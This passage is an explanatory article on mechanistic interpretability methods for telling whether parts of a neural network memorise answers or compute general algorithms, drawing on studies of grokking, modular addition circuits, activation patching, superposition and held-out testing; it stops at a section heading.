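# How to tell whether part of a neural network looks up memorised answers or runs a general algorithm

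## What separates a lookup table from an algorithm inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an answer through many multiplications and additions. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers the network multiplies by, called weights, until its answers on a set of examples match the right ones. Training doesn't constrain how the network produces those answers. Part of it may store the answers to the training examples, like a lookup table, and another part may carry out a procedure that also works on inputs outside the training set. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, have several methods for telling the two apart. They apply these methods to whole networks and to components, which are parts that can be studied alone. A component can be a neuron (a unit that outputs a single number, its activation), a layer of neurons,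 or a small group of either.

Addition modulo 113 can be done with a lookup table or an algorithm. The algorithm adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 + 20 gives 7. A table with one entry for each of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs gives the same answers, so the answers alone can't show which method produced them.

A network that has seen only some of the pairs is easier to judge. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained small networks on 30% of the pairs and held back the rest. Accuracy on the training pairs soon reached 100%. On the held-back pairs it stayed low until around 10,000 passes through the data, then climbed to nearly 100%. Until that climb, anyone who checked only the training pairs would have thought the network could add. A table filled from the training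 pairs has no entries for the held-back pairs, so it could only match guessing, which gets one in 113 right. A middling score can still come from a table, though. If the training pairs were drawn at random, a table that also treats a + b and b + a as the same entry would get about 30% of the held-back pairs right.

Lookup tables and algorithms also differ in how much storage they need. Each answer takes about 6.8 bits, so the full table takes about 87,000 bits. Raising the modulus to 1,009 expands the table to just over a million pairs and about ten million bits, but changes only one number in the rule. If the network size needed for a task keeps growing with the number of cases, that suggests a table.

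The most direct evidence comes from inside the network, where an algorithm computes intermediate quantities that a lookup table doesn't require. In Nanda and colleagues' network, these were sines and cosines of the inputs at a few frequencies. When the researchers removed those frequencies, performance fell to chance; when they removed the other 95%, it improved slightly. The removal is the important part of the experiment because a quantity can be present in a network's activations without affecting the answer.

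### Why "it could be a table" is always true

We can't tell a lookup table from an algorithm by asking whether a component can be written as a table, because any component can be written that way over a finite set of inputs. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind made this point in a post on how language models recall facts. If a neuron outputs 3 when the input is the name LeBron James, 1 when it is Aaron Judge, and so on through a list of names, then it equals the sum 3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + …, which is a lookup table over names. The network's output is then a sum of such tables. The same is true of a network that classifies handwritten digits, as long as its inputs are restricted to the 70,000 images in the standard collection.

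Any neuron can be described by a table of its inputs and outputs, but some also have a shorter description that holds for inputs outside the table. The team distinguishes microfeatures, which pick out a single example or a few closely related ones, from macrofeatures, which many examples share and which could help with new ones. For a neuron in an image classifier that fires on vertical edges, "vertical edge" is a better description than the table, and it lets us predict how the neuron will respond to new images. In a task of pure memorisation, no helpful macrofeature exists, so the table is the only description. This makes lookup hard to prove, because a researcher who fails to find a rule may simply have missed it.

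The definitions in use therefore depend on inputs outside the training set. If Nanda and colleagues had trained on all 12,769 pairs, no such inputs would have remained, and only the storage required and the internal quantities could have shown whether the network used a lookup table or an algorithm.

### Lookup, heuristic, algorithm

A lookup mechanism stores an answer for each case and has no principled answer for cases it did not store. In an example from the Google DeepMind post, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers is little help in working out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for.

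A heuristic is a narrow rule that applies to a pattern of inputs and raises the scores of some answers, without determining the answer alone. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found one in a single neuron of Llama3-8B, a language model from Meta. The neuron is highly active on subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits (the model's scores for each possible next piece of text) of the numbers in that range. On "226 − 68 =" it raises the logit of the right answer, 158, but also those of 157 and 171.

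Many of these together form a bag of heuristics, and their combined boosts usually pick out the right answer. Suppose a second neuron boosts results that end in 8. Only 158, 168 and 178 now get a boost from both neurons, and a third neuron that boosts results from 140 to 160 leaves 158 in front, although none of the three subtracts. The bag also handles pairs that were never in training, provided its patterns cover them, so success on held-out inputs is stronger evidence against a plain lookup table than for an algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues think language models do arithmetic this way, while Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, propose a single procedure that manipulates numbers laid out along a helix.

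An algorithm applies the same operation to every input in a domain, including inputs never seen in training. The modular adder does this by representing each number as an angle on a circle, adding the angles and reading the answer from the resulting angle.

Lookup tables, heuristics and general algorithms lie on a scale, which is roughly how many inputs one piece of the mechanism serves. The boundaries aren't sharp, since a heuristic that covers two inputs is hardly different from a pair of table entries. Many tasks also need more than one kind of mechanism. For example, adding "s" gives the plural of most English nouns, but "child" needs its own entry.

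A network can learn a general rule and memorise individual examples at the same time. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) shows this in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically. A fixed rule labels most of the training examples +1 or −1. The remaining fraction, ε, gets random labels, which a model can reproduce only by storing them. The training data does not mark which examples are which. The paper measures error separately on new inputs that follow the rule and on the random labels in the training set. With enough spare capacity, a model can do well on both, so a high score on new inputs is no evidence that it has memorised nothing. The balance depends on the model's design and on regularisation (a penalty on large weights), which can improve performance on the rule while making recall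 of the random labels worse.

### Tables inside algorithms

Column addition is an algorithm, but it uses a lookup table. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) works through 147 + 255. The units give 7 + 5 = 12, so you write 2 and carry 1. The tens give 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, so you write 0 and carry 1. The hundreds give 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the answer is 402. Someone doing this on paper remembers that 7 + 5 = 12 instead of deriving it each time. With ten possible digits on top, ten below and a carry of 0 or 1, there are 200 cases to remember, and they are enough to add two numbers of any length. A table of all sums of two three-digit numbers would need 810,000 entries and would not cover four-digit numbers.

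So the answer depends on which part of the network the question is about. The part that supplies "12" for 7 and 5 is a lookup, but the circuit it belongs to, meaning the connected components that together produce the behaviour, is an algorithm. Commercial models may contain something similar. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's 2025 study, the model it examined has an internal feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that promotes answers ending in 5. This feature is a table entry on its own, and whether it is part of an algorithm depends on what the rest of the circuit does with it.

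The carry is the quantity to look for in the rest of a column-addition circuit. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on multiplication encodes the carry at a blank position before each digit of the answer. The paper attributes the lack of a carry algorithm in large language models to their training data, which never required them to carry systematically.

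### Neurons as keys and values

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, numbers) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. Its layers update these vectors by adding to them. Attention heads move information from one position to another. Feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, work on each position separately and hold about two thirds of the weights.

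Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, gave the standard way to read an MLP layer neuron by neuron. Leaving out constant terms, the layer computes

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here x is the incoming vector, and each neuron i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The product of x and the key measures how well the input matches the neuron's pattern. The function f, which typically turns negative numbers into zero, converts this product into the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies the value by the activation and adds the result to its output. In the later layers, one can often read the value as a list of tokens that the neuron promotes.

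The researchers tested this on a 16-layer model by sampling 160 keys and collecting the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Human annotators found at least one pattern for every key. For example, one key in the first layer fired on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer fired on text about television shows. The link between values and the output was weaker. In the upper layers, a value's top token matched the next word of the text that most activated its key only up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

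The word "memory" can mislead here, because the formula only describes how an MLP layer is built, and a layer can use it for a table, for heuristics or for trigonometry. In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) build such a table directly, constructing MLPs that store a given set of facts without training. But in the model that Geva and colleagues studied, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least about 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron. In those cases the prediction came from the sum of the neurons' contributions, and reading any one entry would not have revealed it.

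### Changing a component to see what depends on it

Activation patching replaces a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. She then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces the output of one MLP layer with the saved one, and records how much the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" change. Repeating this for every layer shows where the model processes the landmark. Both prompts are English sentences about a location, so components that handle only the language or the general topic do not show up.

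Copying from the altered prompt into the original shows which components the answer depends on, while copying from the original into the altered one shows which are enough to restore it. Restoring one component does nothing if the answer also depends on a second that is still broken, and breaking one does nothing if another can replace it. Transformers do contain such backups. In one case that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a test that breaks one component at a time can make an important one look minor.

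Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, used patching to study addition. They selected the neurons most sensitive to the units digits, saved their activations on 261 + 512 = 773, and copied them into a run on 347 + 231 = 578. The model answered 573, with the units digit of the first sum and the other digits of the second. In Llama 3 8B, patching the neurons for a given digit produced the intended mixture in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. This is good evidence that the model handles digit positions partly in separate groups of neurons, as column addition does. It doesn't show whether each group applies a rule or looks up one of a hundred stored digit sums, since either would pass the test. The main experiments also left out sums with a carry, in which one column affects the next.

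Ablation is a blunter method that removes a component's contribution by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the average because zero has no special meaning for an activation. They prefer patching to either form of ablation because it tends to keep the network closer to its normal working state.

Researchers also use ablation to check a proposed circuit. They ablate everything outside it and ask how much of the model's performance survives. That share is the circuit's faithfulness, which Nikankin and colleagues compute as

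$$F(c) = \frac{NL(c) - NL(\emptyset)}{NL(M) - NL(\emptyset)}$$

NL is the score of the correct answer divided by the highest score of any answer. The researchers measure it with only the circuit c intact, with the whole model M intact, and with every component set to its average (∅). Their arithmetic circuit in Llama3-8B reached 0.96. Figures from different papers are hard to compare. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that go into such an ablation, including the size of the parts and the value that replaces them, and no two of the earlier methods it compares agree on all six. A high figure also doesn't indicate what kind of mechanism the circuit uses, since a circuit that consists of one big table can be perfectly faithful.

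### More features than neurons

Reading neurons one at a time assumes that each represents one feature of the input, but many neurons in language models represent several. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) suggest that this happens because a network can represent more features than it has neurons. It does so by giving each feature a direction in the space of activations and letting the directions overlap, which they call superposition. In their simplest example, a network has to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. It keeps only the two most important features when all five are usually present, but keeps all five when each is rare.

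The five directions point from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners. When one feature is on, its two neighbours receive a false signal about 0.31 times as strong, and the two far features receive a negative one. Adding a small negative offset and then setting negative numbers to zero removes both. Errors return when several features are on together, so the scheme works well only for features that seldom coincide.

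Because of superposition, a network can hold a table with more entries than it has neurons, so a low neuron count doesn't show that it has learned the rule. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023) considers a language model that reproduces passages from its training text word for word. Giving each passage its own neuron would be very wasteful. The model is in the middle of at most one passage at a time, so the passages' directions can overlap with almost no interference. Memorised cases are about as rare as a feature can be, which makes them ideal for superposition, and the small networks in the study did store single training examples this way. *Computation in Superposition* describes a hand-built network that recognises valid pairs of first and last names by computing in superposition. A table still needs more capacity as the number of cases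 grows, so comparing the sizes of a table and a rule remains somewhat useful, but counting neurons greatly underestimates how much a network can hold.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained on the activations of the first. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers z, nearly all of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds x from z as a weighted sum of directions, one for each unit of z. These units are the dictionary features. In the version with the simplest formula, training minimises

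$$\|\hat{x} - x\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The first term is the error of the rebuilt vector x̂. The second, the sparsity penalty, adds up the sizes of the entries of z, and a larger λ pushes more entries to zero. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest entries. Researchers then look at the text that activates a unit most and try to name what it responds to, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers.

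Researchers disagree about how useful these features are. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review large comparisons in which simpler methods beat sparse autoencoders at detecting a known concept or steering a model towards it. They argue that sparse autoencoders are still useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. If the claim in the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is right, the plain key–value reading is almost as interpretable and needs no second network. Both terms of the loss can fall whether a unit follows a general property of the input or fires only on one particular token or training example, so a dictionary feature with a neat label may still be a lookup-table entry.

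## Small trained networks in which the answer is known

Researchers can find out how often a test for lookup is wrong only by running it on networks they already understand. The best-understood networks are small and do modular arithmetic or some other artificial task for which someone can write down the right formula in advance. A test that fails on these networks is a bad one, but a test that succeeds may still depend on knowing the formula, and researchers don't have one for pretrained language models. Even for ordinary addition, they disagree about whether the models use a proposed trigonometric formula.

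### How a small transformer adds

The network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add modulo 113 has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. It receives a, b and an equals sign, and outputs a logit for each possible answer c from 0 to 112. By the end of training it works in three steps.

The network first computes cos(wₖa) and sin(wₖa) for each input number a, where wₖ = 2πk/113. This places the 113 numbers on a circle, with consecutive numbers k/113 of a turn apart. The network in the main experiment relies on five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), so it has five circles, each with the numbers in a different order.

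The attention and MLP layers then combine the two inputs. If α = wₖa and β = wₖb are the angles of the two numbers on one circle, the combination follows the standard identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$

$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

The result is the angle for a + b. Subtracting 113 takes no extra step, because 113 corresponds to a whole number of turns.

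Finally, the output weights compute, for every candidate c with its angle γ = wₖc,

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma) = \cos(\alpha+\beta)\cos\gamma + \sin(\alpha+\beta)\sin\gamma$$

and add up the results for the five frequencies. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. For 100 + 20 that is c = 7, since 120 − 7 = 113. A single frequency would barely be enough, because the nearest wrong answer on the circle scores 0.998. But wrong answers that are close on one circle are usually far away on another. If all five frequencies had equal weight, the right answer would score 5 and the best wrong answer about 2.6.

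Nanda and colleagues checked this account by replacing or removing parts of the network. They fit 433 of the 512 neurons well with a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency. Replacing those neurons' activations with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3%. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer, averaged over examples. In their account, the MLP layer affects the logits through just ten directions, one sine and one cosine per frequency. When they removed those ten directions and kept everything else, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

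### Clock and Pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this procedure the Clock, because we add angles in the same way when we work out that a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1. The procedure must multiply a quantity from a by a quantity from b, which attention can do. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and others with attention fixed at a constant value so that it couldn't multiply anything. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy, but the networks with constant attention appeared to use a different procedure, the Pizza.

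The Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between the points for a and b is

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The part in brackets is a direction that depends only on a + b. The factor in front depends on a − b and sets how far the midpoint lies from the centre, and on which side. All pairs with the same sum therefore have their midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network only has to work out which line it is, or which pair of opposite pizza slices the midpoint falls in. It can do this with absolute values, which ordinary MLP neurons compute easily. For one circle, the logits of the two procedures are

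$$Q_{\text{Clock}} = \cos(w_k(a+b-c)), \qquad Q_{\text{Pizza}} = \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is a weakness because the sum can't be recovered from a circle on which the two numbers are opposite each other. On a twelve-hour dial, the midpoint of 3 and 9 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 4 and 10, although the sums are 0 and 2. A Pizza network makes up for this by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues cut a Pizza network down to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%, while a Clock network's was still 100%.

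The same factor can be used to tell Pizza and Clock networks apart, which accuracy cannot do. Zhong and colleagues measured how much the logit of the right answer varies among pairs with the same difference a − b, relative to how much it varies overall. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, is near 0 if the difference determines the logit and near 1 if it has no influence. It was 0.17 for their example of a Pizza network and 0.85 for their Clock network.

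Many of their networks fitted neither description. Only about 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, had clearly circular arrangements of the numbers. Networks without circles also reached perfect accuracy, but someone who searched only for circles would have found no rule in them. Some arranged the numbers along a line or a looping curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left these for later analysis.

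Two later papers dispute that the Clock and the Pizza are different algorithms. In one, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that both are versions of one method, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. In their account, each neuron supplies a looser condition by firing for a set of answers close together on its circle, and only the right answer satisfies enough of these conditions. They also find that the number of frequencies in a network grows with the logarithm of the modulus, whereas a full table of sums would grow with the square of the modulus.

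Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, re-examined the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They analysed all the neurons of one frequency together and found that the neurons' inputs formed the same flat disc in the "Clock" network as in the "Pizza" network, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99% of the variance. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave similar results. The researchers concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice.

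This disagreement is about how to describe the rule correctly, and nobody involved thinks the networks use a table. The disagreement matters to anyone who reads neurons one at a time, because a neuron that fires for one set of answers and raises their logits looks exactly like a heuristic. In these networks, that neuron is part of a procedure that covers every input, which you can only see by studying the neurons as a group.

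### Watching the rule form during training

The long delay between fitting the training pairs and getting the held-back pairs right is known as grokking. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) first reported it in networks trained on small, artificially generated datasets. The accuracy curves make it look as if the network suddenly replaces a table of memorised answers with a rule. To check whether it does, Nanda and colleagues used their knowledge of the rule the network finally learned to define two new versions of the loss.

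Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies. It is low when the rule gives the right answers by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the key frequencies, so it is low when the network can get those pairs right without the rule. This works because a memorised table is not tied to particular frequencies, so its contribution should be spread over all of them and removing five should do it little harm.

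| Passes through the data | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Loss on held-back pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 (memorisation) | falls | stays high | stays high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 (circuit formation) | rises | starts to fall | stays high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 (cleanup) | levels off | keeps falling | drops suddenly |

The ordinary measurements barely change during the middle period, when the network gets every training pair right but still fails on the held-back pairs. But excluded loss shows that the network is coming to depend on the rule, even for the pairs it had memorised. Performance on the held-back pairs improves only in the last period, when weight decay (a form of regularisation that shrinks all the weights a little at every step) removes what remains of the memorised solution.

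A network can therefore fail on held-out inputs while some of its components already carry out most of a general algorithm. Performance on new inputs fairly tests the whole network's output, but it can miss a general rule if memorised answers still contribute to that output.

Neither measure would have been useful during training, because Nanda and colleagues first read the five frequencies off the finished network and then went back to saved copies from earlier stages. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), describes this as the typical way to construct such progress measures, and grokking as the controlled setting where researchers have demonstrated them most completely. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their measures are specific to small networks on one task, and that they couldn't have predicted when the jump would come.

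### Competition between the two circuits

*Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) builds on an explanation by Varma and colleagues (2023) of why a general rule replaces memorised answers during training. In this explanation, a memorising circuit competes with a generalising circuit that forms more slowly. The memorising circuit needs larger weights for each additional example it stores, while the generalising circuit needs weights of the same size however many examples there are. Weight decay favours whichever circuit achieves a low loss with smaller weights, so the generalising circuit should replace the memorising one above a critical amount of training data.

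Huang and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 113 by varying the width of the network and the number of training pairs. A network of width 64 got almost all held-back pairs right after training on 3,000 pairs, while one of width 32 needed 4,000. The narrower network memorised its training pairs and never generalised when given 2,600, but reached moderate accuracy on the held-back pairs when given 3,000. They interpret this moderate accuracy as a mixture of the memorising and generalising circuits. That is plausible, but they inferred it from the accuracy without looking inside the networks, and moderate accuracy could have other causes, such as a lookup table that uses the stored answer for a + b to answer b + a.

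Huang and colleagues also trained networks on addition together with a second task that required pure memorisation. The network then had to be about 1,570 times larger before it generalised on the addition. They suggest that something similar may be one reason some abilities of language models appear only at large sizes, since these models have to store many facts while learning rules. The experiment doesn't test this in a language model, but it shows how much the result for one task can depend on what else the network has to store.

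### Training on deliberately wrong answers

A network that has finished grokking has mostly lost its memorised solution, so it can't show whether a test detects both memorisation and a general algorithm in the same network. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, built networks that contain both. They trained an MLP with 500 hidden neurons on half of the 9,409 pairs for addition modulo 97, and gave 35% of the training pairs, about 1,650, a random label. Nearly all of these labels break the addition rule, so the network can reproduce them only by memorising them. Without regularisation, the network memorised these labels and also got nearly all the held-back pairs right.

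The next task was to find out which neurons did which job. In the known solution, a neuron's weights follow a wave. As the input number goes from 0 to 96, the weight attached to it rises and falls at one frequency. Doshi and colleagues therefore split each neuron's weights into their Fourier components ũⱼ and measured how concentrated they are, using a quantity from physics called the inverse participation ratio (IPR):

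$$\mathrm{IPR} = \frac{\sum_j |\tilde{u}_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j |\tilde{u}_j|^2\right)^2}$$

It equals 1 if a single component has all the strength and 1/97 if all 97 components are equally strong. A neuron's score is the average over three sets of weights: from the first number, from the second number and to the possible answers. In the network that had learned both the rule and the wrong labels, the scores formed two separate groups, one high and one low.

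Doshi and colleagues then removed neurons one at a time. When they started with the lowest scores, accuracy on the wrongly labelled pairs fell, while accuracy on the held-back pairs and the correctly labelled training pairs remained high. When they started with the highest scores, accuracy on the held-back pairs fell, but the network still reproduced the wrong labels. The second test matters because the first result alone might have meant only that the wrong labels were more fragile, so that removing any neurons would erase them first.

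With a moderate amount of weight decay, the network reproduced only some of the wrong labels and gave the true sum for the other mislabelled pairs. When Doshi and colleagues removed its high-scoring neurons, it reproduced more of the wrong labels than before. The network had stored those labels, but the rule's contribution to the logits had outweighed them. Someone who checked only the network's answers would have concluded that it had never memorised those pairs. With stronger weight decay, the low-scoring neurons almost disappeared, and the network gave the true sum for nearly all the mislabelled pairs. Its accuracy on the training labels was about 65%, lower than its accuracy on pairs it had never seen.

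The division between the groups is imperfect. The waves leave small errors in the logits, and in networks with little or no weight decay, the low-scoring neurons also help cancel these errors. Removing those neurons can therefore change the loss on held-back pairs even when the accuracy stays the same.

A bigger limit on using the IPR elsewhere is that it measures how closely a neuron resembles a solution researchers already know. A low score indicates memorisation here because the only rule the network learns uses waves, but a neuron that followed some other rule could score just as low. Doshi and colleagues also trained a network on wrongly labelled images of handwritten digits. Weight decay again made the network ignore the wrong labels, but they had no measure like the IPR for its neurons because the features that generalise are harder to quantify in images. Researchers studying image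 classifiers trained on noisy labels have to identify the memorising parts without such a formula.

### Exceptions that are worth storing

Doshi and colleagues treat the odd labels as noise that a good network ignores. But a language model should also recall facts that don't follow from a rule, such as the capital of France. In the Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues, the random labels represent such facts, and the network has to recall them as well as learn the rule. Each input is a random list of numbers x, and the rule is the sign of w\* · x, where w\* is a fixed list of weights that the network isn't given.

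With only two possible labels, about half of the random ones match the rule by chance, so a network that has learned the rule perfectly and memorised nothing will still get about half of the facts right. Any test of memory in this setting has to start from that 50% baseline. In the experiment with 97 possible answers, the baseline would be around 1%. The training data is also identical to ordinary noisy data in which someone has flipped a fraction ε/2 of the labels, where ε is the share of facts. A random label counts as a fact rather than noise if the researcher scores the network on recalling it.

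This scoring changes which models do well. Farné and colleagues analyse kernel methods, which make predictions from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs. With the best amount of regularisation, many kernels reach the lowest possible error on the rule, but a much smaller class does so while also recalling every fact. In experiments based on a standard collection of small photographs, the conflict between rule and facts persisted for fixed kernels but was much weaker in deep networks, which learn their own features. The theory predicts the errors of a whole model, so researchers can use it to check whether a test detects the right amount of memorisation, but not whether the test identifies the right components.

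### Memorising and generalising from context

Language models can pick up a pattern from their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied it in a task where they could calculate exactly what predictions memorising and generalising would each produce. They generated sequences from Markov chains with ten states, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. Each chain had its own set of probabilities. They trained a two-layer transformer to predict the next state in sequences from a fixed collection of K chains.

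One good strategy is to work out which of the K chains produced the sequence and retrieve its stored probabilities. The other is to find earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and count what followed them. The first strategy needs a shorter sequence to predict well, but only the second works on a new chain. Each strategy also has a cruder version that uses only how often each state occurs, which makes four in total.

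Gibson and colleagues compared the transformer's predictions with those of all four at many points in training. With few chains, the transformer ended up memorising them, and with many it learned to generalise. With a number in between, it first generalised and later switched to memorising, the reverse of grokking.

The memorising transformer does well on sequences it has never seen, as long as they come from one of the training chains. A researcher who tested it only on held-out sequences from those chains would wrongly conclude that it had learned a general algorithm. Detecting the lookup requires a sequence from a new chain. The held-out inputs must not be covered by whatever the network has stored, which is not always a single training example.

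The researchers also traced the circuit behind each strategy by ablating one connection at a time. The better of the two generalising circuits is a well-known type called an induction head. Its first attention layer adds information about the previous state to each position, and its second finds earlier occurrences of the current state and reads off what came next. The better memorising circuit also begins by collecting information about neighbouring states, but its second attention layer attends more broadly, pooling over much of the sequence to build a summary that identifies the chain. Later parts of the network use this summary to adjust the prediction.

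This arrangement isn't a safe sign of lookup in other networks. In a simplified model of the memorising circuit, Gibson and colleagues found that the same arrangement can also generalise to new chains if the network has a suitable design. A researcher who found a circuit of this shape would still have to test it on new chains to tell whether it retrieves stored probabilities or computes them from the sequence.

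## Testing a component on inputs it was not trained on

The obvious way to find out whether a component is a lookup table is to give it a case that the table couldn't contain and see what it does. With a whole network, this takes little more than held-out data. With a component, a researcher also has to know what reached it and what it contributed, because a wrong final answer can come from any part of the network. A careful test has five steps:

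1. Isolate the component, either by patching its activation or by working out from the weights what it writes to the output.
2. Choose inputs that a table built from the training data could not contain.
3. Check that the earlier layers still encode these inputs correctly. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read one quantity, such as the units digit, from the activations.
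4. Measure what the component adds to the logits.
5. Compare this with what the suspected rule predicts and with what a smoothed table predicts. A nearest-neighbour method, which copies the answers of the most similar training examples, can stand for the smoothed table. So can a kernel method, which weights many examples by their similarity.

The comparison with a smoothed table is necessary because similar inputs often have similar answers. Suppose a network was not trained on 57 + 32 but has stored 57 + 31 = 88 and 57 + 33 = 90. It could get the right answer, 89, by averaging the two stored answers, without adding 57 and 32.

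Isolating the component can be the hardest part of the test. According to *Beyond the Readout* (2026), one language model multiplies by refining the product from a rough size to an exact value over many layers. Patching a single layer of that model would test only one stage of the multiplication.

### Inputs a table could not contain

Researchers mostly build these inputs by combining familiar parts in new ways, increasing length or depth, altering a rule, or switching to a new domain. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) tested both new combinations and greater depth, using sequences of nested brackets. Small transformers had to predict the closing bracket that matched an opening bracket at least ten positions earlier. The training data had 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting.

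One test set kept the training data's patterns of opening and closing brackets and changed only the bracket types, so that ([])[] might become {()}(). A table of patterns with blanks for the types could pass this test. A second set used patterns that never occurred in training, and a third had deeper nesting. The transformers' accuracy was 100% on the familiar patterns, nearly 100% on the new ones, and about 75% on the deeper ones.

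Another way to separate reasoning from recall is to change the rule of a familiar task. For example, 7 + 5 is written 13 in base 9, but a model that recalls the base-10 sum will answer 12. This test works well for a whole model but poorly for a component, because a component that uses a general algorithm to add in base 10 would also answer 12.

Another method is to change the input slightly and measure how fast performance falls. *Learned or Memorized?* (Djiré, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models for code this way on 19 benchmarks. It recorded each model's largest drop in performance between one level of disturbance and the next, on the theory that performance falls abruptly when a model relies on memorised answers. StarCoder had drops of up to 0.8 on some benchmarks, while QwenCoder's mostly stayed below 0.4. But the researchers point out that a large drop can also mean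 that the model lacks the knowledge to solve the changed problem. A small drop is ambiguous too, because a model that already fails on the original problem has little performance to lose.

### Hold-outs that defeat a smoothed table

An experimenter can choose a hold-out for which copying any similar training example gives the wrong answer. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, trained two-layer transformers to predict how a row of 101 cells changes, where each cell is 0 or 1. A cell's next value is 1 if the cell and its two neighbours contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Three cells can form only eight patterns, and the training loss ignored every position where one chosen pattern occurred.

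Suppose the hidden pattern is 111, whose right answer is 1. The three patterns that differ from it in one cell (011, 101 and 110) all give 0. The three that differ in two cells give 1, and 000, which differs in all three, gives 0. Let the patterns vote with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ according to how many cells differ, counting an answer of 1 as +1 and an answer of 0 as −1. The total is

$$-3w_1 + 3w_2 - w_3$$

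Closer patterns get at least as much weight as more distant ones, so w₁ ≥ w₂ and the total can't be positive. This means no weighting by similarity favours the right answer. The same argument works for the other seven patterns.

The transformers sometimes still got the hidden case right. With 50 passes through the data, 8 of 80 runs succeeded. Gray then trained longer on the six patterns on which no run had succeeded, and 47 of 60 runs succeeded. The networks could learn the hidden case because they had to predict four steps in a row, with their own predictions fed back in, so a wrong value at a hidden position led to errors at visible positions later on.

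This rules out interpolation between similar inputs, but not a lookup table. Training could fill in seven of the table's entries directly and the eighth through that entry's later consequences. Gray also fitted a formula to two of the successful networks and recovered the odd-number rule exactly. However, the formula has eight coefficients, enough to reproduce any table of eight entries. The fit confirms only which function the networks compute, which is all Gray claims.

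### A pair of operators that never occurred together

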